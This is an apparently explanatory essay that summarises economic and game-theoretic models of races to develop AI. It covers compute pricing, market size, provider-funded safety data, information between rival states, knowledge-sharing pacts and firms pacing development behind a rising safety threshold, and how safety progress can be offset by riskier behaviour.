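Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy compute (computing power) at a price r and divide it between performance and safety. A firm that spends X_p units on performance and X_s units on safety gets

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how well each kind scales with compute. The size of the safety tax depends on θ. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves s. A negative θ would describe a market in which only safe products perform well, which may be true of self-driving cars.

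The number s is the odds that a firm does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 10% chance that it does. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any firm can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The winner gets 1 if no firm causes a disaster, and every firm loses d if any firm does.

These equations have no simple general solution, so a computer searches for equilibria. It starts with a guess at each firm's spending, finds each firm's best response to the others, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many combinations of parameters and present them as robust observations rather than proofs.

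The first finding is that, when firms are identical, cheaper compute raises the risk if θ is greater than α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller. When the price falls, firms buy more compute for both performance and safety. If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, s rises by 41% if θ = 0 but falls by 29% if θ = 2, because the extra performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work improves it.

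The next table applies the equations to two identical firms with α = β = 0.5 and d = 0.5. Each row starts from the value of A that gives each firm a 10% chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 19%. The paper studies prices, not safety progress, so the columns in which A doubles are inferred from its equations.

| θ | Original risk | Compute at half price | A doubles, behaviour unchanged | A doubles, actual risk | Offset share when A doubles |
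|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 15% | 10% | 12% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 10% | 13% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 19% | 20% | 10% | 16% | 0.7 |

More productive safety work reduces the risk in every row, but firms offset more of the reduction when θ is high. At θ = 0, performance does not make a system harder to secure, so the whole offset comes from firms spending about a third less on safety, which resembles crowding out. At θ = 2, firms cut safety spending by only 11% but spend 60% more on performance, which is mostly risk compensation.

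These results hold only if the progress is real. If both firms wrongly believe that A has doubled and adjust their spending accordingly, the risk rises from 19% to 22% at θ = 0 and to 29% at θ = 2.

Some research makes both safety and performance work more productive. In these equations, only the ratio of A to B^θ affects the risk. If A and B both double, the risk falls to 12% at θ = 0, stays at 19% at θ = 1 and rises to 21% at θ = 2. The effect therefore depends heavily on θ, which is hard to measure. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with scale on certain benchmarks, but acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales than on how performance does.

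### Why subsidies for cautious firms are unreliable

A government or a cloud provider could also offer cheap compute to only one firm. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the firm gets so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that d is above zero and that the prize is fixed. A firm that also valued performance for its own sake might keep using the cheap compute to improve performance further.

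A small subsidy to one firm can raise the total risk, because its rival is still close enough to catch up by trading safety for performance. In the θ = 2 example, halving one firm's compute price raises the total risk from 19.0% to 19.4%. The risk returns to about 19.0% when that firm pays a tenth of its rival's price, and drops to about 13% when it pays a thousandth.

The model gives only limited support for subsidising whichever firm is more careful. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that one firm judges A correctly while its rival thinks safety is easier than it is. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the subsidy should go to the careful firm. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the rival may be safer. If any firm can cause a disaster, not just the winner, helping the careful firm is not reliably better even when the two disagree widely.

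Subsidising the less careful firm can be safer because the two firms react differently to falling behind. When the careful firm gets the subsidy, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful firm's own precautions may not make up for this. When the rival gets the subsidy, it is under less pressure to cut corners, and the careful firm gives up less safety to compete. The same problem arises if the careful firm has more to lose from a disaster (a higher d) instead of more realistic beliefs. In that case, subsidising the less careful firm is safer for many parameter values.

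If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive firm (the one with the higher B) is better than subsidising its rival whenever θ is above −1. If any firm can cause a disaster, this holds only when θ is high enough, and when θ is very high, the safest policy is to subsidise nobody.

Providing compute is an imprecise way to support safety, because a firm can use it just as easily for performance. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen writes that changing compute prices alone does not look especially promising. He thinks it would probably be much better to give discounts to firms that pass a safety audit.

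### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Jensen and colleagues let each firm buy as much compute as it wants. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead assume that resources are scarce, so a firm that spends more on speed has less for safety. Spending on speed improves the firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety lowers the risk that AGI causes an existential catastrophe but delays its arrival. Fudenberg and Koh describe the paper as adding market structure to the 2013 race model.

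Its main finding is that when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats as familiar the idea that competition leads firms to underinvest in safety, and tries to measure the size of the effect. Extra competitors usually raise the risk in the 2013 model too, but in Polborn's model only the second competitor does.

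A small example, with functions and numbers chosen for illustration, shows how the 2026 results can arise. Each firm spends a share z of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. If it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability z. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. With n firms, each with a budget R, firm i's expected payoff is

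R × [zᵢ(1 − zᵢ) − (z₁² + … + zₙ²)] / [0.1 + R × (z₁ + … + zₙ)]

The numerator is the rate at which the firm gains from its own safe wins, minus the rate at which it loses from catastrophes caused by anyone. The denominator accounts for waiting, with a discount rate of 10% a year. Budgets add up to 1 across the industry, so AGI would take one year on average if every firm spent everything on speed.

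| Firms | Risk when AGI arrives | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk if every budget doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 0.71 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 0.17 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% | −0.08 | 26.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | −0.22 | 29.9% |

A firm with no rivals hurries only because it dislikes waiting. Competition gives a firm a second reason to hurry, which is to win the prize before its rivals do, and the firm ignores the catastrophe risk that its haste creates for them.

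### The critical market size

The third column changes sign at three firms, the critical market size in this example. With three firms, each has an expected prize of 0.25, which is a third of a 75% chance of a safe prize, and an expected loss of 0.25, from a 25% chance of losing 1. With four, the expected prize falls to 0.18 and the expected loss rises to 0.26, so each firm would prefer that AGI never arrived.

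The four firms race even though each expects to be worse off for it, because a firm that put its whole budget into safety would have no chance of winning but would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe. After discounting, its expected payoff would fall from −0.06 to −0.18. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work. This reasoning may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn of extinction while investing billions in the technology, though a leader who thinks their own company is the safest would behave in the same way.

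The critical size also determines whether richer firms are safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk of catastrophe on arrival when the market is below the critical size and raises it when the market is above it. In the example, if U is a firm's expected payoff, the firm's best choice is

z = (1 − U)/4

Speed ends the race sooner, so a firm that expects to gain from the race has more reason to be careful. Doubling every budget brings AGI closer, which magnifies the firms' expected gain or loss. With two firms, U rises from 0.12 to 0.15 and they become slightly more careful. With four, U falls from −0.06 to −0.07 and they become slightly less careful. With three, U is zero whatever the budgets are, so the firms' level of care doesn't change.

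### Consolidation, resource limits and public projects

These results suggest that limiting compute is riskier than it might seem. Cutting every firm's resources slows the race and makes it safer when the market is crowded, but in a concentrated market the slower race comes with less careful firms. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring a combination of policies that would limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

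A firm may also gain by committing to a slower pace. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm can credibly promise to spend 20% of its budget on speed instead of 22.1%. Its rival's best response is to reduce its own share slightly, to 21.6%. The overall risk falls to 20.9%, and both firms are better off, though the rival gains more. The promise has to be binding because the first firm would otherwise want to speed up again. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support industry-wide regulation for a similar reason, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

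The paper finds that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private firms to be more careful. The second effect depends on what the private firms get if the public project wins. Suppose a public project joins the two firms, has the same budget as each of them, and spends 5% of it on speed. If its success is worth nothing to the private firms, they spend 22.5% of their budgets on speed, slightly more than before. If its success is worth 0.3 to each, they spend 21.8%, slightly less than before. The overall risk falls in both cases, because the project sometimes wins and is much less likely than the firms to cause a catastrophe.

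### What the critical size implies for safety progress

We can also use the example to infer how these firms would respond to outside safety progress, though this is not one of the paper's findings. Suppose researchers halve the danger of speed, so that a winner's risk is z/2. Firms can then go twice as fast at the same risk, just as they could with a doubled budget, so the last column of the table also gives the risk after this progress.

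For a single firm, the risk falls from 14.5% to 11.6%. It would have fallen to about 7% if the firm had not changed its behaviour, so the offset share is 0.6. The share is 0.93 for two firms and exactly 1 for three. It rises to 1.02 for four firms and 1.05 for ten, where safety progress raises the risk. In this example, safety progress therefore lowers the risk only if the market is below the critical size of three firms, at least until firms spend their whole budgets on speed and cannot go any faster.

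The backfiring is small, and the exact match between safety progress and bigger budgets depends on the assumption that risk is proportional to the share of the budget spent on speed. If risk depended on the total amount of safety work instead, a bigger budget would have a further advantage. Firms that expect to lose from AGI's arrival have less reason to use safety progress to become safer, and this result seems more likely to hold generally.

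The assumption that safety and speed compete for the same resources is also too strict for a company with customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab that can take compute for safety either from capability research or from the services it sells. Taking it from services gives customers less service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In the baseline, doing this early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. A lab in a race might therefore add safety without falling behind on capabilities, though it could lose revenue and customers to a rival that didn't do the same.

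### When the provider pays for safety

Many companies adapt an AI model bought from a provider instead of building their own, so the provider does much of their safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how such companies respond to this. One example is competing travel agencies that use the same provider's language model in their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

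The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to train its model on. It then bargains with each firm over fees. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. If n is the provider's safety data (counting the model's basic safety as one unit), a firm adds

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's data transfers to the firm's own tasks. The target k_m is the total at which one more unit of data would cost the firm as much as it would save by reducing accidents. The firm makes up any shortfall between the provider's contribution and that target.

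Suppose a unit of safety data costs a firm 1, and accidents cost it 10,000 divided by the units of safety data it has. When the firm has 100 units, one more saves about 10,000/100² = 1, which equals its cost, so k_m is 100. If ρ = 0.5, the firm responds to the provider as follows.

| Provider's data | Its value to each firm | Firm's own data | Total | Total if the firm had kept its own data at 99 |
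|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 119 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 199 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 299 |

This is crowding out without any increase in speed. The firms cannot build a more capable model, so they save the money instead. Until the provider reaches 10,000 units, its work replaces the firms' own work one for one, and the offset share is 1. At 40,000 units, a firm has no work left to withdraw, and the cost of accidents halves. The cost would have fallen by two thirds if the firm had kept its own data at 99, so the offset share is 0.25. Total safety never falls, because a firm has no reason to cut its own work by more than the provider has added.

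The provider may stop far short of 10,000 units. In Tsoy's model, it bears none of the cost of accidents and gains from safety only through higher fees. Suppose it serves ten firms, can bargain for 40% of what they save, and pays 0.1 for each unit of data. It stops at 400 units, where one more would save the ten firms 0.25 in total but raise its fees by only 0.1, which is what the unit costs. All the firms might gain if they jointly paid it to do more, but bargaining over fees one firm at a time does not lead to this.

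Competition affects safety differently here than in the AGI race. Each firm bears the cost of its own accidents, so a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. As a result, firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. More competition can still reduce total safety work, because it also lowers the profits that make such work worth paying for.

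### Free safety and cheaper safety

The formula implies that if outside researchers gave every firm a safety dataset, firms would respond as they do to the provider's work, so the dataset would improve safety only if it took a firm past its target. This is an inference, since Tsoy does not model outside researchers.

Other kinds of safety progress work better in the same example. If researchers halve the price of safety data, a firm that relied almost entirely on its own data raises its total from 100 to 141 and spends about 70 instead of 99. If they instead halve the cost of accidents at every level of safety data, the firm cuts its total to 71. Accidents then cost it 71, compared with 100 before and 50 if it had kept its total at 100, so the offset share is 0.41.

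Regulation can raise the total by setting a legal minimum above 100, which forces firms to do more. Tsoy finds that such a minimum never reduces the provider's investment, though a very strict one could make firms give up using the model. A minimum would not prevent crowding out, however. If it were 150, free safety data would reduce what the firms had to supply themselves, but the total would stay at 150 until the free data covered the whole requirement.

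Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the firm. Extending the formula to such harm is speculative, but if the firm in the example counted only a quarter of the cost of accidents, its target would fall from 100 to 50. The firm would be less safe without help, but it would also have less safety work of its own to withdraw, so the provider's work would start to reduce accidents at 2,500 units instead of 10,000.

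## States racing with uncertain knowledge of each other

States competing over a dangerous technology rarely start out equal, and each may know little about how advanced the other is. A lead can make both sides more careful or make the weaker side desperate. Which of these happens also influences the effect of safety progress.

### A leader and a laggard

The two states in Stafford and colleagues' low-enmity example were equally advanced, but the model also allows one to be ahead. Knowledge has three levels. The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and each state has some chance (25% in the example) of moving up a level in each period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without any danger. Until then, each state can either wait or deploy what it has.

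A state that deploys AI at the limit of its knowledge takes what may be called the cutting-edge risk. This risk is as high for the laggard deploying a less capable version as for the leader deploying its most capable one, because the laggard understands its version poorly. The leader understands the less capable version better and can deploy it with a 5% risk.

The more capable version goes first. If it fails without causing a disaster, the rival gets a turn. The most capable version fails in this way 5% of the time and the less capable one 50%. A win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1, where e is enmity.

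Stafford and colleagues vary which state knows more, how hostile the states are, and how severe the tradeoff between safety and performance is. In their model, safety progress means easing that tradeoff by lowering the cutting-edge risk.

### Easing the tradeoff

When enmity is 0.3, the states' behaviour changes twice as the cutting-edge risk falls, at just over 20% and at about 17%. The next table applies the model's rules to five levels of that risk, using the safest equilibrium for each.

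| Cutting-edge risk | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Overall risk with the previous row's behaviour | Actual overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the less capable version | – | 4% |
| 19% | Deploys the less capable version | Waits | Deploy the most capable version | 4% | 10% |
| 16% | Deploys the most capable version | Deploys | Deploy the most capable version | 9% | 17% |
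| 10% | Deploys the most capable version | Deploys | Deploy the most capable version | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | Deploys the most capable version | Deploys | Deploy the most capable version | 6% | 6% |

At 25%, the leader can wait, because even if the laggard catches up, both will deploy the safer version. At 19%, a tie would lead both states to use their most capable versions, so the leader tries to win first to avoid that. Going from 25% to 19% has no direct effect, since nobody was deploying at the cutting edge, and the whole increase in overall risk comes from changed behaviour.

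Below about 17%, the laggard also takes more risk, deploying technology it would previously have held back. Its accidents add less than one percentage point to the overall risk. Most of the increase comes from the leader, which switches to its most capable version so that the laggard seldom gets a turn.

Further progress then lowers the overall risk, but never back to 4%. Even if the cutting-edge risk fell to 5%, matching the leader's safer option, the overall risk would be about 5%. It stays above 4% because neither state waits any longer. When both waited, the leader had a 57% chance of mastering the technology before the laggard caught up.

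In a more hostile race, with an enmity of 0.6, the laggard deploys whenever the cutting-edge risk is below about 31%. Lowering that risk from 25% to 16% therefore reduces the overall risk from 27% to 17%. In the friendlier race, the same progress raises the overall risk from 4% to 17% because it makes the laggard less cautious.

### When a close race is safer

It might seem that two states would be most reckless when they are neck and neck. Stafford and colleagues find that this depends on enmity and on p, the chance that deploying the less capable version ends the race, whether in a win or a disaster. They multiply the two together, which gives three regions:

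- If e × p is no more than twice the risk of the leader's safer option, neither state deploys before mastering the technology, and there is no risk.
- If e × p is somewhat higher, the laggard waits but tied states deploy, so a close race is riskier than an uneven one.
- If e × p is higher still, the laggard deploys too, and an uneven race is riskier than a close one.

The first boundary is easy to derive when learning is slow. Two tied states that both wait are equally likely to master the technology first, so each expects to lose e/2. A state that instead keeps deploying the less capable version, at a risk of d each time, eventually causes a disaster with probability d/p. Waiting is better if e/2 is no more than d/p, that is, if e × p is no more than 2d.

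In the paper's illustration, d is 1%, the cutting-edge risk is 11%, and each state has only a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. With p set at 14%, the model gives the following risks.

| Enmity | e × p | Laggard | Overall risk, uneven race | Overall risk, tied race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

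In the last row, each attempt by the laggard has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. It tries anyway because it considers defeat almost as bad as disaster. If it caught up, it could make the same attempt with a 1% risk of disaster.

The difference in the middle row is tiny because learning is so slow. In the earlier example with faster learning and a cutting-edge risk of 25%, the overall risk is 4% in the uneven race and 9% in the tied one. Stafford and colleagues prove the pattern only for cases where the safer option is safe enough, the cutting-edge risk is intermediate, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. Their calculations suggest that the pattern is more general.

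Other countries could in principle make a dangerous race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this approach and think reducing enmity, which never raises the minimum risk in their model, may be more effective. Choosing which side to help would also require knowing how far apart the two states are.

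### Three information settings

The states in that model always see each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues return to the 2013 race model and ask what happens when progress is harder to see. They keep its three settings, in which states know nobody's capability, only their own (private information), or everyone's (public information). The Soviet biological weapons programme, hidden in closed cities, is an example of private information, while American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953 made capabilities public.

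They change the rule for winning so that the higher score no longer always wins. They use the difference rule described earlier, in which decisiveness (m) sets how much a small lead helps. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. The next table uses the paper's equations for two states with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
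|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 57% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 62% | 28% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 33% | 42% |

If states don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the risk in this example is zero at every value of m. Otherwise, races generally become more dangerous as m rises, because a state gains more by dropping a precaution. The exception is the last step under public information, where the danger falls because bad luck can no longer cost the leader the race. The leader then needs only to stay just ahead, so it keeps the extra precautions it would otherwise have dropped to widen its margin.

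Public information is riskier than private information only when the race is decisive enough. The riskier of the two switches just below m = 3 in this example, and at m = 6 in the paper's own example, where e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44.

### Two effects of revealing capabilities

Revealing states' capabilities to each other lowers the risk for some pairs and raises it for others. When m = 5 and both states have a capability of 1, the risk is 43% if each knows only its own capability. If they learn that they are equal, each reduces its safety further and the risk rises to 60%. When one state has a capability of 1.5 and the other 0.5, revealing this lowers the risk from 22% to 17%, because the leader learns that it is far enough ahead to be careful and the laggard learns that reducing safety would gain it little.

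Lower decisiveness mainly weakens the harmful effect. Two states that know they are level choose a safety level of

s = 2/(em)

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, this is zero when decisiveness is unlimited, 0.4 when m = 5, and 1 when m = 2. A state with a capability of 1 that doesn't know its rival's capability changes much less, from 0.5 to 0.57 and then 0.85. It never learns that it is in a close race, so it was not cutting its precautions so drastically in the first place.

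*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the paper, attributes the 2013 finding to two "extreme assumptions". The first is that the higher score wins for certain, however small the lead. Knowing this, two equal rivals keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until they have none left. The second is that only the winner's safety matters. Relaxing the second assumption raises the risk in all three settings, so the first accounts for the reversal.

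The disagreement therefore depends on how decisive a real race is. Emery and colleagues suggest that an AI race would be decisive if developers could reach transformative AI by scaling up known methods, especially if the AI's abilities appeared suddenly at a certain size. If developers still had to find new ideas, luck would matter more and openness would be safer. Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States put far more money into the project and its scientists became secretive.

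Emery-Xu and colleagues give other historical examples. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production without proving it. American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly, then discovered in 1961 that they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik publicly revealed a close race, and the United States sped up its satellite programme. South Africa's hidden nuclear programme did not prompt its rivals to race. These examples fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and building more missiles is not the same as taking fewer precautions.

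### Safety progress when luck matters

In the extended 2013 model, with public capabilities and maximum enmity, making recklessness less dangerous had its full effect because the runner-up had no precautions left to drop. But when luck also affects the race, even very hostile states keep some precautions, and safety progress can lead them to drop them.

Take two equally capable states with e = 1 that know each other's capabilities, and suppose reckless development becomes a fifth less dangerous.

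| Decisiveness (m) | Original risk | Behaviour unchanged | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 48% | 68% |
| 20 | 90% | 72% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The less decisive race is the safest before and after the discovery, but it is the only one in which the discovery increases the risk. At m = 20, the states run out of precautions to drop before they have offset the whole improvement. If precautions instead slowed states down by a fifth less, the risk at m = 5 would fall from 60% to 50%, because a state would gain less ground by dropping a precaution.

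### Trading knowledge for restraint

States in these models cannot make agreements. If they could, each state could also use its knowledge of what a rival is doing to make its own restraint depend on the rival's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain among firms too.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact of this kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, two states can fund research in each period. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. Each discovery has a small chance of being transformative AI, which brings its owner a lasting advantage and its rival a lasting loss.

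Under the pact, the laggard stops researching. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends permanently and the two states usually go back to racing. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gains technology without having to do the research. Failures are also less frequent, because only one state is researching and it shares only what it has already tested.

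The pact may fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one example, reaching transformative AI first is worth 1 per period, coming second means a loss of 4, and exclusive use of an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9.

| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Fails |
| 2 | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Holds |
| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Willing to stop | Fails |

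A pact in which the leader compensates the laggard for restraint works only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three discoveries ahead no longer fears the laggard enough to keep compensating it. The pact also requires high stakes, because if the loss from coming second is only 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap but the leader would never offer it.

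The range of workable gaps also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If these are worth little, a laggard far enough behind stops researching, with or without a pact. If they are worth a great deal, no gap suits both states, so the states race. A laggard far enough behind would still accept the pact, but the leader would not offer it.

Paying the laggard to stop racing often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the laggard stops, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader may then stop paying. A laggard that expects this will resume racing while it still has a chance, so a leader that anticipates this will not pay in the first place. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. Payments can still work in some cases, including some where sharing knowledge fails.

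The pact can also survive imperfect monitoring. It can hold when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is researching, for example if transformative AI is far off or failures are damaging enough to deter cheating. It can also hold when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, if the leader shares on a fixed schedule. But a run of bad luck could leave the leader with nothing to share, and the pact would then collapse without anyone having cheated.

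The closest historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final 1968 version promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so.

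Some scholars deny that the treaty was meant as such a trade, and security guarantees also helped to limit the spread of weapons. Some evidence suggests that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Shared knowledge can thus help a country do what the treaty forbids. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises similar concerns that even cooperation on AI safety could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up or expose sensitive information.

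### How fewer accidents could start a race

The risk of accidents helps sustain the pact. A leader that does not fear competition from a distant laggard may still share technology with it to prevent the laggard's research from causing accidents that harm them both. If research became less dangerous, the leader would have less reason to share. This follows from the model, though Stafford and Trager do not present it as a result about safety progress.

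Safer research can also bring in a laggard that was staying out of the race even though no pact required it to. Suppose a laggard too far behind to win has a 25% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery would be worth 0.3 to it in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.95, a period of research is worth 0.25 × 0.3 × 19, or about 1.43. If research costs 1 and the laggard expects harm of 0.5 from its own failures, the total of 1.5 exceeds that value and it stays out. It would enter if safer research cut the expected harm below 0.425.

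If researchers then halve the chance of failure, the cost falls to 1.25 and the laggard starts researching. At this gap, the leader would not share technology to keep the laggard out, because the harm avoided would be too small. Neither state has become less careful, but two now do research, each with half the original chance of failure. The laggard's entry therefore offsets the entire improvement, leaving the expected number of failures per period unchanged.

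## Firms that can slow down and wait for safety to catch up

Under Stafford and Trager's pact, one side gives up research altogether. Firms could instead all keep developing AI but limit themselves to a safe speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published the same month, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

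### A race against a rising threshold

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A firm's capability therefore grows faster than the threshold at full speed, and at the same rate as the threshold at speed g.

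The risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no danger while that firm is at or below the threshold, but once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Pausing does not remove the danger straight away, because the firm keeps the capability it has already built and has to wait for safety to rise to that level.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit is

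exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both firms profit if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, two firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader decides how far to go before it pauses, and it has to let its lead disappear in order to pace.

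### Three levels of risk

In the simplest version, the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two cutoffs then determine what the firms do:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If the risk is below the first cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and firms tied at the threshold will not pace forever. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

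For example, let α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, with time in years and a discount rate of 15%. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 5 points of growth, which is worth having only if the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%. But a leader whose rival always races would lose 10 points of growth by slowing to the speed of safety, so it will slow down only if the yearly risk is above 10%.

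The next table gives the value of each outcome to a firm as a multiple of its current yearly profit. The fourth column is for a lead so large that the rival never catches up.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival always races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Pacing |

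At 3%, a firm that races gets at least 12.5 whatever its rival does, so it would break any promise to pace.

At 8%, both firms would rather pace, but each has to believe that the other will. *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic took a similar position in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. In one example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm with a small lead slows down at the threshold. If its rival also paces after drawing level, both are safe from then on. If the rival races on, the leader gets only a brief period of safety and loses its lead, leaving it about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

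At 15%, racing is not an equilibrium because a firm with a lead would rather slow down. This reasoning applies only when one firm is ahead. If two firms are exactly level and one is certain to keep racing, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh's definition of equilibrium requires a firm's plan to make sense from every position, including those where one firm leads. Under a weaker definition, which they use later in the paper, two level firms can end up racing however high the risk is.

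Firms could also threaten to race forever if either stops pacing. This threat can sustain pacing when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. That condition gives the same lower cutoff for risk as before, so the threat does not help when risk is below it. Cooperating firms do not always choose safety, because if they are patient enough, they can sometimes earn more by taking turns to develop dangerously than by pacing.

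### Why faster safety progress favours pacing

Suppose safety research speeds up, so that g rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Pacing firms' profits now grow by 8% a year, compared with 10% for racing firms, so there is much less to gain from racing. The lower cutoff drops from 5% to 2% and the upper one from 10% to 4%. At a yearly risk of 3%, the firms could only race before, but now they can pace. At 8%, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

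Firms also become willing to wait longer as g rises. Suppose the yearly risk is 8% and two level firms are already above the threshold. At g = 0.5, they will pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years, which means they can be up to 1.1 units of capability above the threshold. Otherwise they will race forever. At g = 0.8, they will wait up to 4.7 years and can be up to 3.8 units above. Firms that only start to think about slowing down late in the race may already be too far above the threshold to want to.

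Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress also favours pacing when the risk grows with distance above the threshold, as long as it does not grow at an increasing rate. But in that case racing can still occur even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because firms that race then pull ahead of safety only slowly, which makes racing less dangerous as well as less rewarding.

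The next table uses the same example, except that the yearly risk is now proportional to the distance above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing is an equilibrium if each unit adds at least | Racing is an equilibrium if each unit adds at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.8 | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.95 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Approaching 1 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |

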